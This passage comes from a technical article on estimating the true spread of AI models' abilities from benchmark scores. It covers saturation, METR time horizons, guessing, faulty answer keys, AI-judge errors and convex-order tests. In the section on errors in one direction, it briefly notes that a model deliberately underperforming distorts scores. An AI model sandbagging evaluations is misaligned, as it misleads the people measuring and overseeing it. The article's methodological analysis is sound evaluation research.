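| Number used in the formula | Standard error of the gap | R | Index | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √500, about 22 | 7.4 points | 0.41 | 0.85 | high |
| 500 | 1.6 points | 1.93 | 0.02 | low |

When Akhtar and colleagues used n itself, only 18.3% of the 60 benchmarks stayed in the same saturation bin, out of five. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the two versions of the index. The index is therefore reasonable for ranking benchmarks, but its value doesn't measure their noise.

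Even with n restored, the bins wouldn't test whether the models differ. The second row counts as low saturation, although its gap of 1.93 standard errors falls just short of significance at the 5% level. If a leaderboard had only five models, with identical true scores and independent noise, the gap between first and fifth would average about 1.64 standard errors, which gives an index of 0.07, also low. The formula also ignores the noise that models share on the same questions and the effect of picking the top five by score.

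A high index doesn't establish that the scale is compressed either, because the formula has no separate term for closeness to the ceiling. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, applied the index to different kinds of task. The highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all had nearly perfect top scores. Most writing benchmarks had top scores well below the maximum, and all but one were highly saturated. Majumdar attributes this to a limit that no model can pass on writing tasks, because what counts as a good answer depends partly on the reader. A noisy grader or models that happen to be equally good could also produce this pattern. The logistic curve gives a definite reason to suspect hidden differences in ability on the mathematics benchmarks, but for the writing benchmarks an analyst would first need to find out where the curve levels off.

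Akhtar and colleagues also found that larger tests had lower saturation, partly because the formula gives a larger test a lower index for any fixed gap. The average index rose with benchmark age, from 0.51 for benchmarks released in the past 24 months to 0.60 for those over 60 months old, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

### Using the way models solve easy questions

Two models that both answer a question correctly may differ in how they reach the answer. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether such differences can reveal ability when scores no longer do. It uses transcripts, the full records of a model's reasoning, messages and tool use.

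The study simulates saturation with older results. For each half-year, it uses the models available in the previous half-year as references to predict the abilities of the new models, the targets. Questions that the three best reference models all answered correctly form the saturated set. The study measures each target's ability by applying item response theory to the remaining, harder questions. The prediction methods receive only transcripts of correct solutions from the saturated set, so they can't use a target's accuracy.

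The most successful method has an AI judge compare transcripts from two models, then uses the reference models' known abilities to turn these comparisons into an estimate. For 16 target models from late 2025 and early 2026, its average squared error was 0.26, 5.3 times lower than the 1.37 for a baseline that uses only the saturated scores. Three other methods, which scored transcripts one at a time or used features such as their length, had errors between 0.86 and 1.01. These three did not differ significantly from the baseline in the study's overall test.

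The baseline is weak for judging spread. It predicts the reference models' average ability for every target, so it misses both the general progress since the previous half-year and the differences between the new models. Because squared error combines both kinds of mistake, a method that got the progress right but gave all the new models the same ability could also have a much lower error, yet be useless for estimating how far apart they are. A squared error of 0.26 also means that a typical prediction is off by about 0.5 units. If those units match the logistic curve above, that is as large as the standard deviation of ability in the two-group example.

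The judge's error was 0.14 in coding, against 2.14 for the baseline, and 0.26 in cybersecurity, against 1.39. Its advantage in science and mathematics was smaller and not statistically significant. Hiding the models' reasoning raised the error three- to fourfold in coding, cybersecurity and science, which matters because developers of closed models often don't release that reasoning. Even with reasoning hidden, the judge beat the baseline in coding for all six closed models in the study.

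The method failed in mathematics when the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, appeared in early 2025. The average squared error was 0.24 for the three targets that weren't reasoning models and 6.20 for the five that were, because the predictions for those five were 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. Removing the reasoning text reduced the error only to 3.37. The reference models had all been of the older kind, so the judge had no examples of how the new style of answer related to ability.

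This failure is especially bad for measuring spread. The new models had moved well ahead of the others, but the predictions missed much of that lead, so an analyst relying on them would not have seen that the spread was growing. Transcripts can help show that a saturated score hides differences, but the evidence doesn't support using them to set an upper bound.

### Harder tasks

Harder questions address the compression more directly. Let a question's difficulty be the ability at which a model has an even chance of answering it. On a test where every question has a difficulty of 0, accuracy follows the logistic curve above. Replacing half the questions with ones of difficulty 4 makes the steps much more even:

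| Step in ability | All questions at difficulty 0 | Half at 0 and half at 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 23.1 points | 13.0 points |
| 1 to 2 | 15.0 points | 11.1 points |
| 2 to 3 | 7.2 points | 11.1 points |
| 3 to 4 | 2.9 points | 13.0 points |

The gap between the two strongest models is now over four times as large, but the gap between the two weakest has shrunk because neither can answer many of the hard questions. For models with ability between 0 and 4, accuracy on the second test is nearly linear in ability, so convex order becomes approximately usable again after a change of units.

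METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, builds difficulty into its scale. It reports a model's *time horizon*, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would take. In March, METR (2026) set out the curve behind the estimate:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t))).

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. This is the logistic curve again, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. Longer tasks can extend the range without changing the units.

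The range of task lengths is still limited. METR's suite in March had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours and attributes such wide intervals to near-saturation. The estimate for the previous leader, Claude Opus 4.5, was about five hours, so the true gap between the two could be anywhere from negligible to more than tenfold.

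Near the end of the range, the estimate also depends heavily on the assumed curve. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Better results lowered the estimate because a logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks. Fitting the few that occurred had made the curve shallower and moved its halfway point toward longer tasks. METR also tried a curve that multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, so that even the easiest task has some chance of failure. A few tasks can affect the estimate as much as the choice of curve. Without the suite's public tasks, about 15% of the total, the horizon was just over 7 hours. METR attributes this drop to high scores on RE-Bench, a set of only five tasks.

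The steepness, β, also affects the spread. On the log scale, a model's horizon for 80% success is its 50% horizon minus log(4)/β, so the distances between models are the same at both success rates when every model has the same β. Otherwise, the analyst has to say which success rate the claim concerns. METR found that a single β for all models gave the best predictions for tasks left out of the fit.

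New tasks can also change what the scale measures. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time of the horizon since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks this was partly because the new tasks came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. An analyst comparing spread at two dates should run both groups of models on the new suite rather than use results from the old suite for the earlier group.

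METR has since extended the range again. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented evidence from its evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite. The human times for such tasks are uncertain, because few people attempt them and sometimes nobody succeeds. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in these times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that moved every horizon by the same factor wouldn't change the spread of log horizons, but errors that affect only the longest tasks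 would, because those tasks mainly distinguish among the strongest models.

Equal ratios of human time aren't equal steps in difficulty for AI, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with log time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes but rose almost linearly with log time elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Two pairs of models with the same gap in log horizon may have very different gaps in ability to do the tasks.

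Tasks without a checkable answer are even harder to use. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that its tasks are much cleaner than most real work, and that AI agents do substantially worse when graders assess their work as a whole instead of by an automatic check. The November update added some open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Such failures compress the bottom of the scale as ceilings compress the top. On the logistic curve, abilities of −4 and −3 give scores only 2.9 percentage points apart, the same gap as between 3 and 4. When every model fails a task, their scores on it are identical, even if some came much closer to succeeding than others.

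## Other errors that narrow the scores, and how to detect them

A benchmark can narrow scores at every level of accuracy, even far below a ceiling. If faulty tests make a tenth of the tasks impossible to pass, strong models lose more credit than weak ones, because they would have solved more of those tasks. A straight line describes errors of this kind:

observed score = a + b × true score + noise.

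The constant a shifts every score equally. The *slope*, b, is how much the expected observed score rises per point of true score. Hiew and colleagues assume self-consistency, which requires a = 0 and b = 1. If τ is the standard deviation of the true scores, σ is that of the noise, and the two are uncorrelated, then

Var(observed) = b²τ² + σ².

The shift doesn't affect the spread. When σ² < (1 − b²)τ², the observed spread is smaller than the true spread, so convex order fails.

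Suppose τ is 10 points, b is 0.85 and σ is 3 points. The observed standard deviation is √(72.25 + 9), or 9.0. The maximal-variance estimate can't exceed the observed variance, so the standard deviation it implies is below 10 for any admissible set. A longer test increases the shortfall, because the observed standard deviation falls toward 8.5 as the noise shrinks. On a short test with σ above 5.3, the observed standard deviation would exceed 10 and the upper bound would hold, but only because the noise happened to offset the narrowing.

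A slope above 1 exaggerates the differences between models. The observed variance is then still an upper bound, but a looser one.

An analyst who knows a and b can undo the error by subtracting a from each score and dividing by b. This leaves the true score plus noise/b, which is self-consistent if the noise averages zero at every true score. The standard deviation of the rescaled scores is the observed one divided by b, and it is again an upper bound on the standard deviation of the true scores. In the example, it is 9.0/0.85, or 10.6.

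### Guessing

If a model can solve a share p of four-choice questions and picks answers at random on the rest, its expected score is p + (1 − p)/4 = 0.25 + 0.75p, which has a slope of 0.75 in p. With K choices, the slope is 1 − 1/K.

Whether lucky guesses count as an error depends on the claim. If the claim is about accuracy on multiple-choice questions, they are part of the true score and the slope is 1. If it is about how much the models know, they make the scores too close together.

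*MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, corrects for guessing with chance-adjusted accuracy. For a question with K options, it replaces the result (1 or 0) with

(result − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K).

Blind guessing then earns zero on average. With four options, a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one −1/3. Applying the formula to each question separately also works when questions have different numbers of options.

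Suppose models know 60% of the answers on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points. On 198 four-choice questions, with half the binomial noise variance, the observed standard deviation would be about 7.8 points. Dividing by 0.75 to correct for guessing gives an upper bound of 10.5 points, slightly above the true value.

Models often guess better than chance. Suppose one model knows half the answers on a four-option test and guesses blindly on the rest, while another knows 70% and can rule out two options on the rest. Their expected scores are 62.5% and 85%. This gap of 22.5 points is larger than the true gap of 20, so the slope is above 1, and adjusting for chance would widen the gap to 30 points.

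Another option is to let models decline to answer. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) compared several scoring schemes on 31 models, including negative marking, which gives 1 point for a right answer, −1/(K − 1) for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. If no model abstains, the scores are the same as with chance adjustment. But GPT-5 models rarely abstained, while Command-R+, an older open-weight model, often did. Abstaining doesn't change the expected score of a model that can only guess at random, but a model that could rule out one of four options loses an average of 1/9 of a point each time it abstains. Differences in how often models abstain can therefore add spread that has little to do with knowledge. The ranking under negative marking was still close to the ranking under ordinary scoring.

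### Wrong answer keys and faulty tests

If a share f of the questions is flawed but otherwise like the rest, and no model gets credit for them, the slope is 1 − f. Audits of two leading benchmarks suggest that f can be large, but also that models often get credit for flawed questions.

For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 of the benchmark's 500 software tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features it left out.

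These flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. If they were all impossible to pass, the slope would be about 0.84 across a wide range of models. It could be much lower for the strongest models, because the flaws are concentrated in the hard tasks. Suppose two models solve all 362 unaudited tasks and would solve 80% and 50% of the audited ones if the tests were fair. Their true scores would differ by 8.3 points. With 59.4% of the audited tasks impossible, the observed gap would be 3.4 points, a slope of 0.41.

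However, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a specific parameter name, and the model's reasoning included that name, which it had memorized from the software's release notes. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, so flawed tasks can also widen the score gap between a model that has memorized such details and one that hasn't.

OpenAI later audited a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of its 731 public tasks were broken. If every broken task were impossible, no model could score above about 70%. The best pass rate had already reached 80.3%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some broken tasks can be passed because their tests check too little and accept incomplete fixes. It would therefore be a mistake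 to set the slope to 0.7 just because 30% of the tasks are broken.

Revised answer keys allow a more direct check. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects. They verified 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. They also reported scores for seven models on the text-only questions before and after the repairs:

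| Model | Original score | Revised score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 |

The standard deviation of the scores fell from 7.3 points to 6.6 after the repairs. Regressing the original scores on the revised ones gives a slope of 1.09 (standard error about 0.08). The size of the gains implies that repairs changed the question or answer in about 26% of the items scored. If models had earned no credit on those items before the repairs, the slope would have been about 0.74, which these scores clearly rule out. The models scored between 8% and 20% on the flawed items, and these scores were more spread out than those after the repairs.

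So errors in this test's answer key lowered every model's score by 8 to 12 points without bringing the scores closer together. The revised key is also imperfect. Zhai and colleagues used answers from several AI models as evidence during the review, which may have favored answers that models tend to agree on. Some errors may also remain in the version most evaluators use. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam had a wrong or unphysical reference answer.

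On easier benchmarks, a few wrong labels barely narrow the spread of accuracies but can hide large differences in ability. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) relabeled parts of fifteen nearly saturated benchmarks and found that on most of them, label noise caused more than half of the models' apparent failures. Suppose two models have true error rates of 1% and 4%, and 4% of the labels are wrong. Their observed error rates are about 5.0% and 7.8%. The accuracy gap shrinks only from 3 points to 2.9, but the gap on the logit scale shrinks to about a third of its true size.

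Wrong labels can also change the ranking of models with similar scores. If 3% of the labels are wrong and one model happens to match a third of them while another matches none, the first gains one percentage point. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) warns that once leading systems are within a point of one another, wrong labels start to determine their order.

### Automated graders

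A grader makes two kinds of error. Its *sensitivity* is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its *specificity* is the share of wrong answers it rejects. A model's expected score is then

(1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true score.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this equation, with a slope of sensitivity + specificity − 1. A perfect grader has a slope of 1, and one that accepts answers at random has a slope of 0. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, an AI judge accepted 10.4% of the checklist elements missing from an answer and rejected 0.1% of those present. Its slope was therefore about 0.895.

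To correct the scores, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends solving the equation for the true score:

corrected score = (observed score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The analyst estimates sensitivity and specificity from a sample of answers that people have also graded. This works well if the judge treats all the models alike. It can fail badly otherwise, as Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, demonstrates with two models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The gaps here are Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen 2.5's, in percentage points:

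| Subject and judge | Slope for Gemma 3 | Slope for Qwen 2.5 | True gap | Raw gap | Gap after shared correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 |
| Math, Gemma 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | 4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 |

The shared correction uses one estimate of the judge's errors for both models. In every row, the raw scores put the wrong model ahead, and the correction makes the error larger because it divides the gap by a number below 1.

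The slopes in biology are very low, but the raw gaps are more than twice the true gap. The judges were worse at rejecting Gemma 3's wrong answers than Qwen 2.5's, and such differences between models also spread the scores out. A low slope therefore implies narrower scores only when the judge's error rates are the same for every model.

Fiedler recommends estimating the judge's errors separately for each model. In biology, the most robust method that used separate samples got the direction of the gap right but estimated its size at 13 to 15 points. Human grading is safer when the judge is this inaccurate.

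Even a shared slope may be hard to measure. For Mistral Large grading Gemma 3 in math, the 95% interval for the slope ran from 0.30 to 0.49. If that range applied to a whole group of models with an observed standard deviation of 4 points, the corrected standard deviation could be between about 8 and 13 points. An analyst who needs an upper bound should divide the observed standard deviation by the lower end of the interval.

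### Scores that are already shrunk

Some statistical methods produce estimates of ability or accuracy that are already pulled toward the group's average. One example is the *posterior mean*, which is often used with item response models. It is the average true score among AI models that would give the same answers, given an assumed distribution of true scores.

In the earlier example, half the models have a true score of 0.6 and half have 0.8, and noise adds or subtracts 0.1. A model with an observed score of 0.5 must have a true score of 0.6, and one with 0.9 must have 0.8. An observed score of 0.7 could come from either group with equal probability, so its posterior mean is 0.7. The three distributions have the same mean, but their variances differ:

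| Scores | Values | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior means | 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.005 |
| True scores | 0.6, 0.6, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.010 |
| Observed scores | 0.5, 0.7, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.020 |

Among models with the same posterior mean, the true scores average to that value. This is self-consistency with the roles reversed, so the posterior means are a mean-preserving contraction of the true scores rather than a spread. Applying convex-order denoising to them would narrow a distribution that is already too narrow.

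The slope model gives the same result. Models with a true score of 0.6 have posterior means that average 0.65, and those at 0.8 average 0.75, so the slope is 0.5, which equals the reliability of the observed scores.

The variance of posterior means can serve as a lower bound on the true variance. An analyst needs such a bound for the earlier date to claim that models have converged. But the bound holds only if the assumed distribution of true scores is right. If that distribution is too wide, the model shrinks the scores too little, and they may still be more spread out than the true scores. Before using scores from a statistical model, an analyst should therefore check whether they are posterior means and, if so, obtain the raw accuracies or unshrunk estimates.

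### Errors in one direction

Contamination, selective reporting and weak elicitation push scores up or down instead of scattering them around the truth. Their effect on the spread depends on which models they affect:

Var(true + error) = τ² + Var(error) + 2 Cov(true, error).

An error that is the same for every model doesn't change the spread of scores. An error that favors stronger models covaries positively with capability and widens the spread, while one that favors weaker models narrows it only if the negative covariance is large enough to outweigh the variance the error adds.

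Suppose two models have true scores of 60% and 80%. Adding 8 points to both measured scores leaves the gap at 20 points. Adding 8 points to only the weaker model's score narrows the gap to 12, and adding them to only the stronger model's score widens it to 28.

**Contamination** means that a model saw the questions or answers during training. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* compared models on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, and on GSM1k, a new set of similar difficulty. Accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new set. Several model families did consistently worse on it, but many models, especially the leading ones, showed little sign of overfitting. Contamination narrows the spread of scores when it mostly helps models behind the leading ones, as it seems to have done there.

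Contamination may now affect the leading models too. OpenAI found that all three frontier models it probed could reproduce parts of some SWE-bench Verified tasks or their solutions. It also found evidence that models that had seen a problem during training were more likely to solve it. If so, the effect on the spread of scores depends on which developers' models have memorized the most.

Correcting an answer key is one way to check for memorized answers, because a model that had memorized a wrong answer would keep giving it. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, reviewers changed 211 labels. GPT-5.5 gained credit on 190 of these items and lost it on 5, so it had mostly given the right answers rather than the published ones.

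**Reporting the best of several runs** raises a score more when prediction noise is larger. With roughly normal noise, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above a typical run. On 198 questions, if prediction noise makes up half the binomial variance, this adds about 2.9 points to a model with 50% accuracy and 1.3 points to one with 95%. The 45-point gap between them therefore narrows, but only to about 43 points, a slope of about 0.96.

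The effect is larger when developers follow different practices. At 70% accuracy on the same test, reporting the best of ten runs would add about 3.5 points, more than the true standard deviation of 3 points in the closely matched group considered earlier. The group would look more spread out than it is if only the leading developer reported its best run, and closer together if only the developers behind it did. Messing estimates that averaging over a well-chosen set of prompts and judges would reduce the scope for this kind of gaming by roughly 43%.

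**Weak elicitation** means that the prompt, tools or time limit keeps a model from showing everything it can do. It narrows the scores when the strongest models lose the most, which is likely if the harness was built for simpler models. It widens them when developers tune the harness for their own leading model and run competitors with default settings. Deliberate underperformance by a model affects the spread in the same way.

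### Adding questions and runs

The simplest check uses only the question-by-question results. The analyst draws many random subsets of different sizes and averages the spread of the models' scores at each size. If the noise is mean-zero, the average spread should fall as the number of questions or runs rises.

This can reveal scores that are already shrunk, because more data makes a statistical model pull them less strongly toward the mean. In these examples, the true standard deviation is always 10 points and the noise in the raw scores is half the binomial value:

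| Scores | 30 questions | 198 questions | Unlimited questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, slope of 1 | 11.5 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| Raw, slope of 0.85 | 10.3 | 8.8 | 8.5 |
| Posterior means | 8.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

The values fall in both of the first two rows, so this check can't reveal a slope below 1. It could even mislead in the second row, because the spread settles neatly at the wrong value.

If the spread of raw scores does not change, noise may be small compared with the differences between the models, or most of the error may come from the prompt or the judge. In Messing's simulations, ordinary 95% confidence intervals became less likely to contain the true value as the number of questions grew, because the intervals shrank while the error from prompts and judges stayed the same. The analyst should therefore repeat the check with more prompts and judges as well.

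### Measuring the slope

To estimate the slope, an analyst needs a *trusted reference*, which is a second measurement of the same models with a slope close to 1. It could be a set of new questions with carefully checked answers and human grading. The reference has to measure accuracy on the same population of questions as the benchmark, because a harder test would have a different slope even if it contained no errors.

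Regressing the benchmark scores on the reference scores gives too low a slope, because the reference contains noise too. The remedy is to split the reference questions randomly into two halves and calculate

slope = Cov(score, half 2) / Cov(half 1, half 2).

If the errors in the two halves and the benchmark are independent, the noise averages out of both the numerator and the denominator, leaving bτ² and τ², whose ratio is b.

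For example, suppose four models have true scores of 50, 60, 70 and 80, and the benchmark has a slope of 0.8:

| Model | Reference half 1 | Reference half 2 | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54 | 49 | 50 |
| B | 56 | 63 | 58 |
| C | 66 | 67 | 66 |
| D | 84 | 81 | 74 |

The benchmark score and half 2 have a covariance of 133.3, and the two halves have a covariance of 166.7. Dividing the first covariance by the second gives 0.8, the correct slope. An ordinary regression on half 1 gives 0.71 because it divides by the variance of half 1, which includes noise.

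Four models are too few in practice. Suppose the true standard deviation is 10 points, and the noise is 3 points on the benchmark and 4 points on each reference half. With 20 models, a slope near 0.85 then has a standard error of about 0.11, so the analyst couldn't tell it from 1. With 100 models, the standard error is about 0.05.

In a closely matched group of 20 models with a true standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error of the slope would be more than 0.5, so the analyst would have to measure the slope in a wider group and assume it also applies to the leaders. That assumption can be wrong. In the SWE-bench Verified example, faulty hard tasks could give a slope of 0.84 overall but 0.41 at the top.

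### Testing the whole distribution

Scores can also be narrowed in one part of the range even when the slope is near 1. The stop-loss curve introduced earlier can reveal this. The analyst adds a constant to the benchmark scores so that their mean equals the reference mean, then calculates the average excess over each threshold t for both sets of scores. The benchmark's average should never be smaller than the reference's.

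Suppose the reference scores are 50, 60, 70 and 80 and the benchmark scores are 40, 66, 76 and 78. Both have a mean of 65, and the benchmark scores have the larger variance. At a threshold of 70, the benchmark scores have an average excess of 3.5, against 2.5 for the reference scores. At 76, the figures are 0.5 and 1.0. The two average-excess curves cross at 74, and convex order fails above that point. The variance alone would not show that the benchmark has lowered the weakest model's score and brought the top models' scores closer together.

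This check requires a reference much more precise than the benchmark. Noise spreads out the reference's scores and can make the benchmark fail the check even when the benchmark's slope is 1.

Kim and colleagues turn the comparison into a formal test. It uses the Wasserstein distance to the nearest contraction, described earlier, with reference scores in place of true scores. To compute this distance:

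1. Assign each reference score a target, which must be a weighted average of the observed scores.
2. Choose the weights so that each observed score contributes its full share across all the targets.
3. Among all such weights, find those with the smallest average squared distance between the reference scores and their targets.
4. Take the square root of that average.

The third step is a quadratic program, which standard software can solve. If the reference scores are 50, 60, 70 and 80 and the benchmark scores are 50, 58, 66 and 74, the distance is 3.7 points. Most of the squared distance comes from the difference in means. After aligning the means, the distance is 2.2 points.

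The test rejects convex order if the distance exceeds a threshold that limits the risk of a false alarm. Kim and colleagues derive thresholds that work for broad classes of distributions, but these are far too high for benchmarks. For accuracies between 0 and 1, with 20 models in each sample and a 5% risk, their threshold is at least 1.8. The distance can't exceed 1, so the test would never reject. Lowering the threshold to 5 percentage points would require nearly 40 million models. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that most of their constants are loose.

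A practical alternative is to simulate the threshold. The analyst takes a plausible set of true scores, adds the measured noise with a slope of 1, and calculates the distance. After repeating this many times, the analyst can use the 95th percentile of the distances as the threshold. This threshold depends on the chosen true scores, so the analyst should try several sets.

Kim and colleagues designed the Wasserstein test for cases where only the two distributions are available, so passing it doesn't establish that the actual pairing is self-consistent. They note that testing self-consistency directly is easier when the pairs are known. Benchmarks usually provide the pairs, because each model has both a score and a reference score. Measuring the slope uses these pairs, so it should come first.

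### Defects that every set of questions shares

Nobody can observe the true scores, so all these checks compare one set of scores with another and can't detect a defect that both sets share. Suppose an analyst splits a benchmark into three parts and uses one as the score and the other two as the reference halves. If guessing gives every part a slope of 0.75, both covariances are 0.75²τ², and their ratio is 1. The scores pass the check even though their expected spread is a quarter too small.

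A different benchmark may contain the same errors. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that errors from GSM8K and MMLU-Pro had passed unchanged into benchmarks built from them, sometimes across many generated versions of the same question. Two such benchmarks can agree closely because they share wrong answers.

Internal consistency doesn't reliably reveal a judge's errors either. KR-20 was almost the same for an AI judge's verdicts as for error-free ones, though random errors at the judge's measured rates would have lowered it by about 0.05. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* attributes this partly to errors that the judge repeats within a response, which can raise KR-20.

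Human review provides the outside evidence that these checks need, but it also misses errors. For SWE-bench Verified, a repaired benchmark, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems before OpenAI selected 500 tasks. The later audit still found serious flaws in 82 of those tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, human reviewers judged 34.1% of the tasks to be broken, while a researcher who made the final judgment with help from AI agents judged 27.4% to be broken.

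Without a trusted reference, an analyst can still report the lowest slope at which a claim holds. If the straight-line model is correct, the true standard deviation is at most the observed one divided by the slope, b. Suppose the observed standard deviation is 4 points and the claim is that the true one is no more than 5. The claim holds for any slope of at least 0.8. It would still hold if a random sixth of the tasks were impossible to pass. But if the models had guessed blindly on four-choice questions they couldn't answer, the bound would rise to 5.3 points, which is too high to support the claim.

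## Using several benchmarks at once

An analyst who has only final scores can use a second benchmark to find how much of the variance on the first is noise. The second-year scores from the earlier example, 0.55, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85, could come from true scores of 0.6 and 0.8 with noise of plus or minus 0.05, or from 0.65 and 0.75 with noise of plus or minus 0.1. Suppose the models also take another benchmark on which each has the same true score, with independent noise of the same size. Subtracting one observed score from the other cancels the true score. The difference is zero half the time and plus or minus twice the noise the other half, so half its average square is the noise variance. This is 0.0025 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. Subtracting it from the observed variance of 0.0125 gives the true variance, which is 0.01 in the first case and 0.0025 in the second.

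Scores on several benchmarks place each model at a point with one coordinate per benchmark. If a single capability determines every true score, the true points may lie on a line, and the distance of the observed points from that line reflects noise. But benchmarks also measure different skills, which can move a model off the line too.

### Kantorovich dominance

For this setting, Hiew and colleagues replace convex order with a weaker relation that uses the Wasserstein distance. With several benchmarks, the squared distance between two models' points is the sum of their squared score differences, and the squared Wasserstein distance W² is again its smallest average over all pairings. With every score measured from the observed mean, a candidate X satisfies *Kantorovich dominance* relative to the observed scores Y if

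W²(X, Y) ≤ E|Y|² − E|X|².

The terms on the right are second moments, the average squared distances from the observed mean. Hiew and colleagues show that the inequality holds exactly when X and Y can be paired so that the covariances between X and the noise Y − X, summed over the benchmarks, equal zero. Convex order requires a pairing in which the noise averages zero at every true score. The new relation is therefore close to the weaker assumption of classical test theory, that noise and true scores are uncorrelated.

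Kantorovich dominance can hold when convex order fails, as in the earlier three-model example. The true scores were 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and the observed scores were 0.62, 0.66 and 0.82, which violates convex order. The squared Wasserstein distance and the difference between the variances are both 0.0008, so Kantorovich dominance holds.

Convex order is worth weakening partly because it is hard to check with several benchmarks. The test at each threshold works only for a single benchmark, so the analyst has to search for a self-consistent pairing instead. Convex order can also exclude every useful candidate. On the four scores 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9, it rejected every normal distribution with a positive variance, whereas Kantorovich dominance accepts those with standard deviations up to 0.127. That limit lies between the true standard deviation of 0.10 and the observed 0.14.

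The weaker relation still keeps the candidate's variance at or below the observed variance, because a squared distance can't be negative, but it allows true scores outside the observed range. Suppose half the observed scores are 60 and half are 80. Following a construction by Hiew and colleagues, a candidate could have 48% of models at 65, 48% at 75, 2% at 40 and 2% at 100. Its variance is 60, against 100 for the observed scores, and the squared distance between them is 40, so it satisfies the weaker relation. Its average excess over a threshold of 80 is 0.4 points, against zero for the observed scores. A regulator concerned with a few very capable models therefore can't rely on the limit that convex order placed on this excess.

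Kantorovich dominance is also not transitive, as Hiew and colleagues show with three distributions. A has a third of its values at −4 and the rest at 2, B has a third at each of −4, 0 and 4, and C has two thirds at −3 and the rest at 6.

| Comparison | Squared distance | Difference in second moments | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A relative to B | 2.67 | 2.67 | holds |
| B relative to C | 4.67 | 7.33 | holds |
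| A relative to C | 14 | 10 | fails |

Because of this, some arguments that worked for convex order fail. For instance, the correction used when the set of five values is only roughly right relied on a chain from the five-value summary to the true scores and then to the observed scores. Under Kantorovich dominance, the summary might not qualify as a candidate. The bound on the true variance still holds because it doesn't need such a chain.

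### From maximal variance to principal components

For many admissible sets, maximizing the variance under Kantorovich dominance gives the distribution nearest to the data. Hiew and colleagues prove this for sets that stay the same when the analyst shifts every candidate or stretches or shrinks it by any factor. Two examples are the set of all distributions on a line and the set of all distributions with at most k values. In the second case, the answer is again k-means.

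The proof uses the fact that rescaling can't bring the nearest candidate any closer to the data:

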